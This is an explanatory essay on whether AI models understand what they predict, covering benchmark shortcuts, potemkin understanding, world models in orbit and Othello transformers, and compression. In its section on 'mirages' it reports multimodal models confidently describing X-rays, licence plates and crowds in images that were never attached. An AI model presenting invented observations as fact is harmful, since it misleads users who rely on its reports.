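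AI researchers were using the same test by 2018. In natural-language inference, a model is given two sentences and must classify whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan and colleagues (2018) gave a simple classifier only the second sentence. It was still right about 67% of the time on one widely used dataset, compared with about a third for guessing. The people who wrote the contradictions had often used words like "nobody", and the classifier had learned to associate those words with contradiction.

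### Answers about pictures that nobody sent

Multimodal models take images as well as text. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked several of them 200 questions about pictures, such as what kind of fracture an X-ray shows, but attached no pictures. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all since replaced by newer ones. On average, they described the missing images as if they could see them more than 60% of the time, without expressing doubt or mentioning that nothing was attached. Gemini 3 Pro reported seeing a specific Texas licence plate and exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked about the same missing tissue slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Asadi and colleagues call these imagined pictures mirages.

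They also ran four models on six standard tests of image and video understanding, with and without the visual material. Without it, the models kept on average 70–80% of their usual accuracy. That figure overstates how much the text of the questions helped, because it includes lucky guesses. One of the tests consists of yes-or-no questions, so a model that scores 80% with images could keep more than 60% of that score by guessing at random. On MicroVQA, a microscopy test with five options per question, guessing would give about 20%, but three of the models scored between 32% and 45% without images, so the text was clearly helping them.

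Asadi and colleagues then deleted from three of the tests every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. This left only about a quarter of each test, and they ran the models with images on the remaining questions. The table gives their results. The scores without images are calculated from their counts of correct answers.

| Test | Model | All questions, with images | All questions, no images | Remaining questions, with images |
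|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 15.4% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 22.1% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 41.1% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 39.1% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 67.1% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 68.2% |
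| | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 72.8% |

Asadi and colleagues say that in every pairing of model and test, the model's score without images was larger than its gain from adding them. By their own counts, this is not true of Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA, where it scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them, or on MedXpertQA-MM, where it scored 37.9% and gained 39.9 points.

The last column also needs care. If three models guessed independently among five options, a question would survive the filter with probability 0.8³, or about 51%, so the filter would delete almost half of a test whose text gave no clues to the answers. The remaining questions are still useful, because each model got all of them wrong without the image. A model that ignored images and repeated its answers would therefore score zero. Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.8% on the remaining MMMU-Pro questions, which is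 good evidence that it uses images there. On MicroVQA it scored 23.2%, little better than guessing. Asadi and colleagues do not claim that models never use images.

The clearest evidence that a model can pass an image test without seeing the images comes from a study of chest X-ray questions. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions from one set, with the images removed. On unseen questions from the same set, it beat all the leading multimodal models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It did so by learning how people and programs write questions about X-rays.

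Researchers had often screened tests for such questions by telling a model that the image was missing and asking it to guess. But when Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 this instruction, its accuracy fell on all three tests they tried, so the usual screening probably misses many questions. They suspect that the model reasons differently when it assumes an image is present, but they did not examine its internal workings to check.

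*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) offers an explanation of how training allows models to ignore images. Training rewards right answers, so when the question alone makes the answer likely, a model that ignores the image does almost as well as one that uses it. The gain in accuracy from adding the image ranged from 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points across ten domains.

None of this shows whether the model used the image in a particular case. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that an answer given with the image present does not show this either. Investigators have to compare that answer with the one the model gives without the image, or look inside the model for signs of the image's influence.

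### Defining a haiku and failing to write one

A model can use everything in a question, answer correctly and still not understand what a person who gave that answer would understand. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why by looking at how exams work for people. An exam contains only a few of the possible questions about a subject, but teachers can draw conclusions from it because people misunderstand things in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one good question will expose the mistake.

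They put this formally. An interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that sorts every relevant piece of text into valid and invalid uses, and *f*\* is the correct one. A keystone is a minimal set of questions *S* that separates the correct interpretation from every wrong one that people actually have:

If *f* is a human interpretation and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*.

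This holds only for human interpretations. A language model might have an interpretation that matches *f*\* on every question in *S* but differs elsewhere. It would then pass the exam while misunderstanding the concept, which Mancoridis and colleagues call potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of legend. The exam is a valid test for models if none of their possible misunderstandings would pass it, which is the case if those misunderstandings are the same as people's.

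A model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should still get about 95% on other questions drawn from the same source. But we can't safely infer that it will do as well on other tasks that use the same concept.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested how often that step fails by asking seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were right 94.2% of the time. Each model then had to use the concepts it had defined correctly. GPT-4o, for example, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme and then, when asked, recognised that it did not rhyme. The models failed 40% of the time both when writing new examples and when editing existing ones. They misclassified about 27.5% of examples, where guessing would misclassify half. Mancoridis and colleagues report the classification rate as 0.55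 because they scale it so that guessing scores 1. The LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* notes that such figures have to be halved to get the share of wrong answers.

In another experiment, Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models had conflicting notions of the same concept. They asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, to judge what it had produced. The models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time overall, but the rate was 32% for GPT-4o and under 2% for o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length.

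There are good reasons to doubt that these rates measure misunderstanding. The LessWrong post objects that students also memorise definitions without understanding them deeply, so a definition would be a poor keystone even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated a similar objection and looked at cases where a model had also classified several examples correctly. Its later answers were only modestly better in these cases, which partly meets the objection. But they didn't give the tasks to a comparison group of people, and relied instead on examples of mistakes that they judged nobody who understood the concept would make. That judgement is convincing for a failed rhyme, but less so for whether the writer of a Reddit post shows "naive cynicism", because two people who understand the term could disagree.

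The models in that study are also old, but newer models still contradicted themselves at least some of the time in a later test. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, again asking each model to produce something and then judge it. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 after producing an example of a concept and 0.67 after producing a non-example. The questions differed from those in the earlier study, so the results do not show whether potemkin rates have fallen.

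More surprisingly, the models with the most consistent answers also repeated more medical mistakes from a set that doctors had confirmed. This does not mean that consistency causes mistakes, because there were only ten models, and within any one model, being more consistent about a concept did not predict more mistakes about it. The link also weakened a lot when Mancoridis and Hitzig left out a test in which the model judges an answer with incomplete reasoning, so it may partly reflect models accepting whatever they have written. Still, the result is a reason not to treat consistency as understanding, since a model can apply the same wrong idea every time.

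### What people's test results rest on

When a person does well in an exam, we interpret the result using what we already know about people. Konigsberg (2026) uses pain as an example in *Beyond Behavior*. We believe someone who reports pain partly because they have a nervous system, a body that can be injured and a childhood in which they learned what the word means. We lack that supporting evidence for a machine, and different processes can produce the same outputs. He concludes that behaviour alone can't establish that a system reasons or understands.

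His point about people helps explain why keystones work for them, since people learn in similar ways and so tend to make similar mistakes. But he underrates how much we can learn from behaviour. Pfungst didn't need to examine Hans's brain to work out how the horse got his answers. Pfungst controlled what Hans could see and what the questioner knew. Good behaviour under ordinary conditions is weak evidence about how a system works, and observing its behaviour under well-chosen changes can provide much stronger evidence.

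### Is the shortcut the test's fault?

Defenders of machine understanding can reply that people use shortcuts too. Students rule out silly options in multiple-choice exams, and doctors lean towards common diagnoses. On this view, a question that gives away its own answer is a flaw in the test, and a system's use of the giveaway doesn't show that the system is incapable.

This is right about what a test score proves. The text-only model's success on chest X-rays discredits that test, but it doesn't show that some other model can't read an X-ray. Finding out requires removing the shortcut and seeing what ability is left. Hans had almost none, since he was right at most 10% of the time when he had no cue. The multimodal models did well on the questions left in MMMU-Pro, but not on those left in MicroVQA. Even the MicroVQA result is inconclusive, because the filter may have left mainly questions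 that are hard for other reasons.

The reply doesn't explain the mirages, though. No badly written option led Gemini 3 Pro to invent a licence plate, and a person would have said that there was no picture. Still, a model that invents plates when it has no photograph could read them accurately when it has one. It would then be bad at noticing missing evidence rather than at using evidence.

Hans could detect head movements so small that even attentive onlookers missed them unless they knew what to look for. His success was real, but he achieved it by tracking the questioner's posture rather than numbers. His case shows that doing well at von Osten's demonstrations doesn't require a grasp of arithmetic, but it leaves open whether some harder test would.

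### What uneven performance shows

AI systems do some difficult things very well and fail at some easy ones. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, notes that this invites two opposite reactions, either that a system could hardly do so well without understanding anything or that it could hardly fail so badly if it understood at all. Both reactions assume that a system either understands or doesn't.

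Freeborn proposes that understanding comes in degrees, and that a system understands some property of a thing if it has an internal model that tracks real regularities in that thing, is reliably connected to it and supports good predictions. This is close to the sense of "tracking" used here. He argues that deep learning systems often meet this standard, but that their understanding is "fractured", made up of many pieces that each work in a limited area instead of a few principles that work everywhere. Some sequence predictors seem to rely on such local rules of thumb. On this account, a failure in one area would show a limit to a system's understanding, but wouldn't show that the system has none.

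This explains the potemkin results well, since a model that misclassifies 27.5% of examples does much better than chance but much worse than its definitions would suggest. But Freeborn does not apply his account to language models. He thinks investigators should first ask whether such models understand language and then, separately, whether that gives them an understanding of the world.

Another risk is that "fractured understanding" describes any mixture of right and wrong answers, including Hans's. The idea needs to predict where the failures will fall, because an overall error rate of 40% is consistent with both partial understanding and reliance on a cue. If a model understands rhyme within limits, its mistakes should cluster beyond those limits, for instance in rarer rhyme schemes, and should stay there when someone rewords the question. If it relies on a cue in the wording, rewording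 should produce mistakes even in simple cases.

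## Planet orbits and Othello boards: what a good sequence predictor has learned

The pattern of a system's mistakes can reveal how it works, but with everyday language it is hard to say in advance which mistakes a system that understands it would avoid. Planetary orbits and board games are easier to study because researchers know the exact rules that produced the data. They can train a network to predict the next item in a sequence and then check whether it has learned those rules. A network that has learned them has a world model, an internal representation of the states and rules that generate the data, not just of regularities in the data.

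Astronomy shows why good predictions might not require knowledge of the underlying laws. Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would be because he had found that they move in ellipses, but he couldn't explain why they did. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from laws about force and mass, which also applied to other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) use this history to ask whether a network that predicts orbits has learned only their shape, as Kepler had, or also Newton's laws.

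### A network that predicts orbits

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems with one to ten planets each and recorded positions at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins, so that each position became a pair of tokens. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, to predict the next token. It had 109 million adjustable numbers, and its training data contained 20 billion tokens.

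On solar systems that were not in its training data, the network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999. R² measures how much of the variation in a quantity the predictions account for, and 1 is perfect. A high R² is easy to achieve on orbits because a planet is usually close to its last observed position. Judging by the errors that Vafa and colleagues report, repeating that position as the prediction would also give an R² above 0.99. But the network's average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than this method's at one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller at a hundred steps.

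### The inductive bias probe

In Newtonian mechanics, a planet's next position depends on the state, which consists of the masses involved and the planet's position and velocity relative to the sun. Vafa and colleagues devised a test, the inductive bias probe, that checks whether a network relies on the state when it learns something new from a few examples. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to generalise in one way rather than another when the examples allow both.

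They also ran the probe on a much simpler world, which makes it easier to follow. A walker starts at the first of five positions in a row and can step right, step left or stay. The sequences "right, right, left" and "stay, right" both leave the walker at position two, so they lead to the same state. "Right, right" leads to a different one. The probe works like this:

1. Give each state an answer of 0 or 1 at random.
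2. Build a small dataset of 100 sequences, each with the answer for the state it leads to.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on this dataset, which means training it a little further on the new task.
4. Get the network's answers for sequences that were not in the dataset.
5. Repeat all this with 100 datasets, and compare the answers for pairs of sequences.

If the network generalises by state, two sequences that lead to the same state should get the same answer, whatever that answer happens to be. Two sequences that lead to different states should often get different answers, since the researchers chose the answers independently. Let φ(*x*) be the state that sequence *x* leads to, and *m*(*x*) the fine-tuned network's answer for it. The probe then measures two probabilities, taken over many pairs and datasets:

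R-IB = P(*m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′), given that φ(*x*) = φ(*x*′))

D-IB = P(*m*(*x*) ≠ *m*(*x*′), given that φ(*x*) ≠ φ(*x*′))

R-IB stands for the inductive bias towards respecting state, and D-IB for the inductive bias towards distinguishing state. Both are needed, because a network that always output 0 would have a perfect R-IB whatever the state. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. In the five-position world, the transformer's top-ranked next step was always legal, but the transformer scored only 0.48 on R-IB and 0.68 on D-IB. An LSTM, an older type of network that processes a sequence one item at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

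Planets do not have a short list of possible states, so Vafa and colleagues compared the orbit network with an "oracle", a simple learner that gets the true state as its input. They fine-tuned the network on 100 small datasets whose answers were a simple function of the state. If the network had organised what it learned around Newtonian states, it should have given similar answers for two inputs whenever the oracle did. Instead, it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

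### Five false laws of gravity

Vafa and colleagues then tried a more familiar quantity, the force between a planet and the sun. Newton's law gives this force as *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the two bodies, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The team fine-tuned the network on the true forces for 1% of the observations from our solar system, and it predicted the remaining forces poorly.

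Next they fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force across thousands of solar systems. They fed its predictions to a symbolic regression program, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. They did this for five samples, which they call galaxies, and got five formulas.

| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| True law | *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*² |
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1 / sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1 / (1/*r* + *m*₂) |
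| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / *m*₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(*e*^*m*₂)) |

Three of the formulas don't include the distance. The errors didn't come from the search program, which found the true law in all five samples when it worked from the oracle's predictions.

The test is complicated by the fact that an orbit gives almost no information about the planet's own mass. A heavy planet and a light one orbit the sun in nearly the same way, although the force on the heavy one is greater. Vafa and colleagues addressed this by including two true force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data. Because the masses in a system don't change, the network then only had to learn how the force varies with distance. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and its force predictions were no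 closer to Newton's law.

So the network's force predictions did not follow Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues also say that the network extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample, but the evidence for this is weaker. According to their appendix, the five samples are different sets of 1,000 points from one test set. A symbolic regression program always returns some formula, so if the predictions fit no simple law, it may return a different poor approximation for each sample just because the points differ.

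In a small side experiment, Vafa and colleagues gave three chatbots the path of a planet and the force on it at 10 of 450 moments, then asked them to predict the force at the other 440. The chatbots were o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. Most of the results were poor. The prompt did not say that the numbers were forces, so the chatbots may not have recognised that Newton's law applied, even though it would have appeared many times in their training text.

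### How a different set-up led to Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) asked in *From Kepler to Newton* why the orbit network had failed, and made three changes to try to fix it.

The first concerned how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues divided each axis into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own list of numbers, which started out random. The network therefore had to learn from the data that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. Liu and colleagues examined the trained network that Vafa's team had released and looked for the direction in its lists of numbers that best matched the true coordinates. The best match had an R² of about 0.86. When they plotted a circular orbit using these learned coordinates, it broke up into four blurred clouds. They argue that a network can't work out the force of gravity without accurate distances, which it can't get from such poor coordinates.

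In smaller experiments with simple waves, they found that the map gets worse with more bins and better with more data, roughly according to

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × *V*^1.33 / *D*^1.15

where *V* is the number of bins and *D* the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins makes the shortfall about 2.5 times larger, and doubling the data makes it about 2.2 times smaller.

But the network still predicted positions almost perfectly, so the bins can't have destroyed the information about position. Liu and colleagues allow that the network might have stored the map in a form that a straight-line fit would miss. The poor fit is a plausible reason why the network had difficulty learning forces, but it doesn't prove that the network had no usable map.

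Their second change was to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of bins. This let small errors build up when the network predicted many steps ahead, and its predicted planets often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to cope with slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, this version predicted orbits better than the best version with bins, whatever the amount of training data.

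The third change was to limit how far back the network could look. Over a short time step Δ*t*, a planet's next position is approximately

*r*(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2*r*(*t*) − *r*(*t* − Δ*t*) + *a*(*t*)Δ*t*²

where *a* is its acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one bends the path towards the sun. The two latest positions are therefore enough to predict the next one, provided the network can work out the acceleration. Liu and colleagues trained networks that could look back over different numbers of positions, and then tested which quantities they could read from the networks' internal states using a straight-line fit.

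| Positions the network could look back on | Fit for the force (R²) | Fit for the shape of the ellipse (R²) | Error when predicting many steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | higher |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | lower |

With two positions, the network's internal states contained an almost exact value for the force, as in Newton's account, and with 100 they contained an almost exact description of the ellipse, as in Kepler's.

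### Does the reply refute the first study?

It refutes the idea that an ordinary transformer can't learn to represent gravitational force by predicting orbits. Vafa and colleagues had claimed only that their own transformer failed to do so, and they called building physical assumptions into such networks a promising approach.

The two studies agree on the more general question. The network that looked back over 100 positions predicted better than the one that looked back over two, but its internal states contained a less accurate value for the force. Anyone who judged the networks by their predictions alone would have picked the wrong one as Newtonian. Liu and colleagues conclude that prediction is "necessary but not sufficient" for a world model.

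Their own success also has limits. They chose a window of two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's laws, and with a window that short, predicting well is almost the same task as working out the acceleration. Their simulated suns all had the same mass, so the network never had to learn how force depends on mass. Their straight-line fit shows that a researcher can read the force from the network's internal states. Vafa and colleagues instead tested whether the network used what it had learned on a new task, and a network could fail that test even if a researcher can read the force from its states.

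Failing to find Newton's law in a network trained on orbits shows that it lacks one particular world model, but it may still have learned another. Planets move in ellipses, so a network that works out an ellipse's size and direction and uses them to predict is tracking a real feature of the orbit. According to the appendix to *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, the simulation produced each orbit by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at a given time. Newton's law explains more than Kepler's ellipses do, but predicting undisturbed orbits doesn't require the extra explanation.

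### Reading an Othello board from a network

Othello is a board game played on 64 squares with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. A player must place a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then flip to the player's colour. A disc can flip many times in a game, so a list of moves shows which squares have discs but does not directly show their current colours.

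Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from 20 million games that a program had generated by choosing legal moves at random. The network never received the rules or a picture of the board, and had to treat the names of the squares as 60 unrelated words. On new games, the move it ranked first was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Li and colleagues also trained another copy without any of the games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate on the full range of games was still only 0.02%, which shows that the network had not simply memorised games.

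To find out whether the network kept track of the board, the researchers used probes. A probe is a small program that learns to predict a fact, such as the colour of the disc on a certain square, from a network's activations. Activations are the numbers the network computes on the way to its output. The best probe got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on a network with random settings.

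The comparison with the random network matters because the moves and the rules together determine the board, so a powerful enough probe could learn to compute the board itself from any network that preserves the list of moves. The random network's activations also depend on the moves, yet the probe could recover little of the board from them. So the trained network must have done much of the computation that gets from the moves to the board.

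Simpler probes, which only take a weighted sum of the activations, at first got at least 20% of squares wrong, and Li and colleagues concluded that the network stored the board in a complicated form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that these probes did badly because they were trained to classify each disc as black or white. A simple probe trained to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent was right about 99.6% of squares. This makes sense because the rules are the same for both players and the network has to predict moves for each in turn. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that simple probes work even on a version of the network with only one layer.

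This result is also a reason to be cautious about negative findings from probes, because a researcher who looks for the wrong quantity can miss information that is there in a simple form. The same could be true of the orbit network, since Liu and colleagues' fit tested for a map in one particular form.

### Changing the board inside the network

A probe finds information that a researcher can decode but that the network might not use. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the Othello finding with an eavesdropper who hears the moves of a game and calls out legal next moves. You discover that the eavesdropper has laid out two kinds of seeds in a grid that matches the board. You would naturally conclude that the grid explains the calls, and you could check by secretly swapping a seed and listening for a different call.

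Li and colleagues did the equivalent with their network:

1. They gave it the first part of a game and let a probe read the board from its activations.
2. They picked one square and adjusted the activations until the probe read a different disc there, and they repeated this in each of the later layers so that the network could not restore the original board.
3. They compared the moves the network then predicted with the moves that would be legal on the changed board.

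If the edit had no effect, the network's predictions would contain 2.68 errors on average, counting both illegal moves it included and legal moves it missed. After the edit, they contained 0.12. Li and colleagues also tried boards that no legal game could produce, and the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This second result is especially hard to explain by memorised move patterns, because no sequence of moves in the training data could have led to those boards.

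Nanda and colleagues got the same effect more simply. They added a fixed list of numbers to the activations at every layer to turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, and the errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10. An edit this simple is unlikely to have worked by accidentally disturbing something else.

These experiments meet the standard for tracking, because the network's internal states mirror the board and changing them changes its moves in the way the rules require. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) also takes the interventions to confirm that these states play a causal role, and Freeborn uses the network as an example of a system with an internal model of its subject. Whether the states also have content is a further question. After an edit, the network is literally wrong about the board only if something makes its states about the board, and the editing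 experiments don't show what that might be.

However, the network seems to have more than one way of finding legal moves. If it always worked out the board first, the complete board should appear in an earlier layer than the moves, but Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game the order is often reversed. They suggest that simpler rules of thumb may be enough late in a game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal. Yet when they edited the board late in the game, the network's moves still changed correctly, with errors falling from 1.99 to 0.11.

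Most of this work concerns the state of the board, but a world model should also include the rules. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) looked for signs of the rules in the same network. They measured the total probability it gives to illegal moves, which is a stricter test than checking whether its top-ranked move is legal. This total rises during the game to about 7% near the end. Probes could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, and could identify whether an illegal move was on an occupied square, trapped no discs or belonged to the other player. Cao and colleagues have not yet tested whether editing these signals changes the network's moves, so the evidence that the network uses these signals is weaker than the evidence that it uses its representation of the board.

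The training data also make a difference. Li and colleagues trained another copy on about 112,000 games by human players, many of them championship games, and the move it ranked first was illegal about 5% of the time. Cao and colleagues describe a 2024 study, also led by Vafa, in which a network trained on championship games could predict a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. It also produced mostly invalid games when the researchers replaced a small share of its moves with other legal ones. The network trained on random games did not treat identical boards differently. Expert players avoid most legal moves, so a network trained on their games can rely more on copying their habits and has less need to track the whole board.

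### Enough of the board to list the legal moves

In the 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues also applied the inductive bias probe to Othello, using a larger transformer than Li's but similar random games. The transformer's top-ranked move was legal 99.9% of the time. They compared it with an "untrained" transformer, which started each new task from random settings without having learned to predict moves. They also gave both networks three new tasks with more training data: judging which colour has more discs, which half of the board has more black discs, and whether black has more discs along the edge.

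| | Untrained transformer | Trained transformer |
|---|---|---|
| R-IB (same answer for the same board) | 0.708 | 0.703 |
| D-IB (different answers for different boards) | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Accuracy on which colour has more discs | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Accuracy on which half has more black discs | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Accuracy on discs along the edge | 96.7% | 99.6% |

Learning to predict moves did not improve the first score and made the second worse. Vafa and colleagues conclude that their networks don't use the board when they learn new tasks. But the other three rows are evidence against this. Those tasks all depend on the colours of the discs, and the network that had learned to predict moves was much better at the first two of them and slightly better at the third.

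They report that networks with better probe scores did better on the new tasks. As evidence, they combine the two scores into a ratio, R-IB / (1 − D-IB), and give the size of its correlation with accuracy but not the direction. Calculating the correlations from their tables for all ten networks they tested gives matching sizes, but the correlations are negative, at about −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96 for the three tasks, meaning that networks with a higher ratio tended to be less accurate. One untrained network with an extreme ratio accounts for much of the negative correlation, but the figures still don't show that a good probe score predicts success on new tasks.

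One possible explanation is that the probe penalises networks for treating similar boards alike. It assigns every board a random answer, so boards that differ by one disc are no more likely to share an answer than completely different ones. A network that represents the board square by square may still give similar boards the same answer, which lowers its D-IB but would help in most real tasks, including counting discs. The equal R-IB scores are also puzzling, since the untrained transformer had learned nothing about Othello. They suggest that R-IB partly reflects how transformers work in general rather than what the trained one had learned about the game.

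Vafa and colleagues suggest, more specifically, that their networks tend to confuse different boards that allow the same legal moves. Two boards can do so when, for instance, they differ only in a disc that doesn't help to trap anything. Predicting legal moves doesn't require a network to tell such boards apart. To test the suggestion, they split the D-IB score by whether the two boards in a pair had the same legal moves. The trained transformer scored 0.625 when the legal moves differed and 0.458 when they were the same. All five types of network they tested showed such a gap. Boards that share their legal moves are probably also more alike in other ways, so general similarity could explain part of it.

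More direct evidence came from training networks of another type, called Mamba, to output the whole board. Their boards often contained mistakes, but even then the legal moves on the predicted board frequently matched those on the true one, which means the networks were often recovering just enough of the board to get the legal moves right.

This can be reconciled with the editing experiments. Li and colleagues judged each edit by whether the network's list of legal moves changed correctly, so their results show only that the network uses the discs that affect legal moves. The probe's record of the board is also imperfect. If it classifies 99.6% of squares correctly and its mistakes are independent, it gets all 64 right only about 77% of the time. A network could therefore keep a good but imperfect record of the board and rely mainly on the parts that matter for the next move.

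Vafa and colleagues may draw too sharp a contrast when they describe their networks as relying on heuristics, or rules of thumb, in place of a coherent world model. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises earlier work as showing that the network first updates its record of the board and then uses that record to predict legal moves. Each of those steps could consist of many narrow rules, such as one for discs trapped along a particular diagonal. Such a patchwork would still track the board, and it would fit Freeborn's idea of fractured understanding. If the network works this way, its mistakes should cluster in positions where the rules conflict or none applies.

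### Information that is present and information that is used

The same gap between decoding and use appears in AI systems that act. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, call an internal model faithful if it preserves the full state of the world and its predictions match what it would have recorded if the action had really happened. A model can meet the first condition but not the second. In one demonstration, they gave a controller the exact state of a cart with a pole to balance, but added noise to its predictions of what would happen next. A probe could still read the state perfectly, but the controller performed worse.

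Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider then tested three kinds of trained system on simple physical tasks like this one. Two of them, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, could score well when they learned from images, even though their internal predictions went wrong within a few steps. They may have scored well because the parts that choose actions make up for prediction errors. Probes could usually read positions accurately from all three kinds of system, but were less accurate for velocities, which a system needs to predict motion. As with the orbits, a researcher who saw only the scores would have overestimated what the internal model had learned.

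Still, information that a probe can decode often matters. Gupta and Leslie (2025), in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, trained transformers on Rubik's Cubes, some of them with extra training in predicting the cube's state. The more accurately a probe could decode the cube's state from a network, the more that network improved in a later round of training by trial and error, especially on harder cubes. This correlation does not prove that the networks improved because they used the information, but it would be a strange coincidence if none of them had used it.

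## A language model as a file compressor: is compression understanding?

A network that predicts Othello moves well can also compress records of Othello games into very small files, because any program that predicts what comes next can serve as a compressor. Some mathematicians and AI researchers think compressing data well amounts to understanding it. Good compression is harder to fake than an exam result, because a lossless compressor has to reproduce every symbol, including those that are hard to predict, and anyone can check the size of the file.

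### How a prediction becomes a file

At about −log₂ *p* bits per symbol, a symbol with probability 0.5 costs 1 bit, one with 0.9 costs 0.15 and one with 0.01 costs 6.6. A file can't contain 0.15 of a bit, so the symbols have to share. Arithmetic coding manages this by turning the whole message into one number between 0 and 1:

1. Divide the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first symbols, in proportion to their probabilities.
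2. Keep the part that belongs to the symbol that actually came first.
3. Divide that part among the possible second symbols, using the predictor's new probabilities, and carry on to the end of the message.
4. Store a number from the final interval, in as few binary digits as possible.

Suppose a message consists of three symbols with probabilities 0.5, 0.9 and 0.01. The final interval has a width of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.0045, and identifying an interval that narrow takes about log₂(1/0.0045) = 7.8 bits, the sum of the bits needed for each symbol. Rounding adds less than two bits to the whole message, however long it is. Anyone with the same predictor can recover the message by repeating the divisions and checking which part contains the stored number at each step.

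The usual training score for a language model is the average of −log *p* over its training text. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, point out that training a model to predict text is therefore the same as training it to compress text. A compressor can also serve as a predictor. If adding "e" to a text lengthens the compressed file by 2 bits and adding "q" lengthens it by 9, the compressor implicitly treats "e" as 2⁷, or 128, times as likely as "q". Delétang and colleagues used this method to generate text, images and sound with gzip, a common file-compression program, though the images were mostly noise.

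### A text model compresses pictures and speech

Delétang and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained mainly on books and internet text. They gave it a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, small greyscale photo patches and recorded speech, split into pieces of 2,048 bytes. The table shows the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

| Compressor | Wikipedia | Photographs | Speech |
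|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| PNG (an image format) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC (an audio format) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Small transformer trained on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |
| Chinchilla, counting its own size | 14,008 | 14,048 | 14,021 |

Chinchilla beat PNG on photographs and FLAC on speech, although its training data probably contained few or no images or recordings. (The paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% and 16.4%.) The small transformer more than doubled the size of the same files. Delétang and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model's ability to pick up a new pattern from the first part of a piece and use it on the rest. One such pattern in photographs is that neighbouring pixels usually have similar shades.

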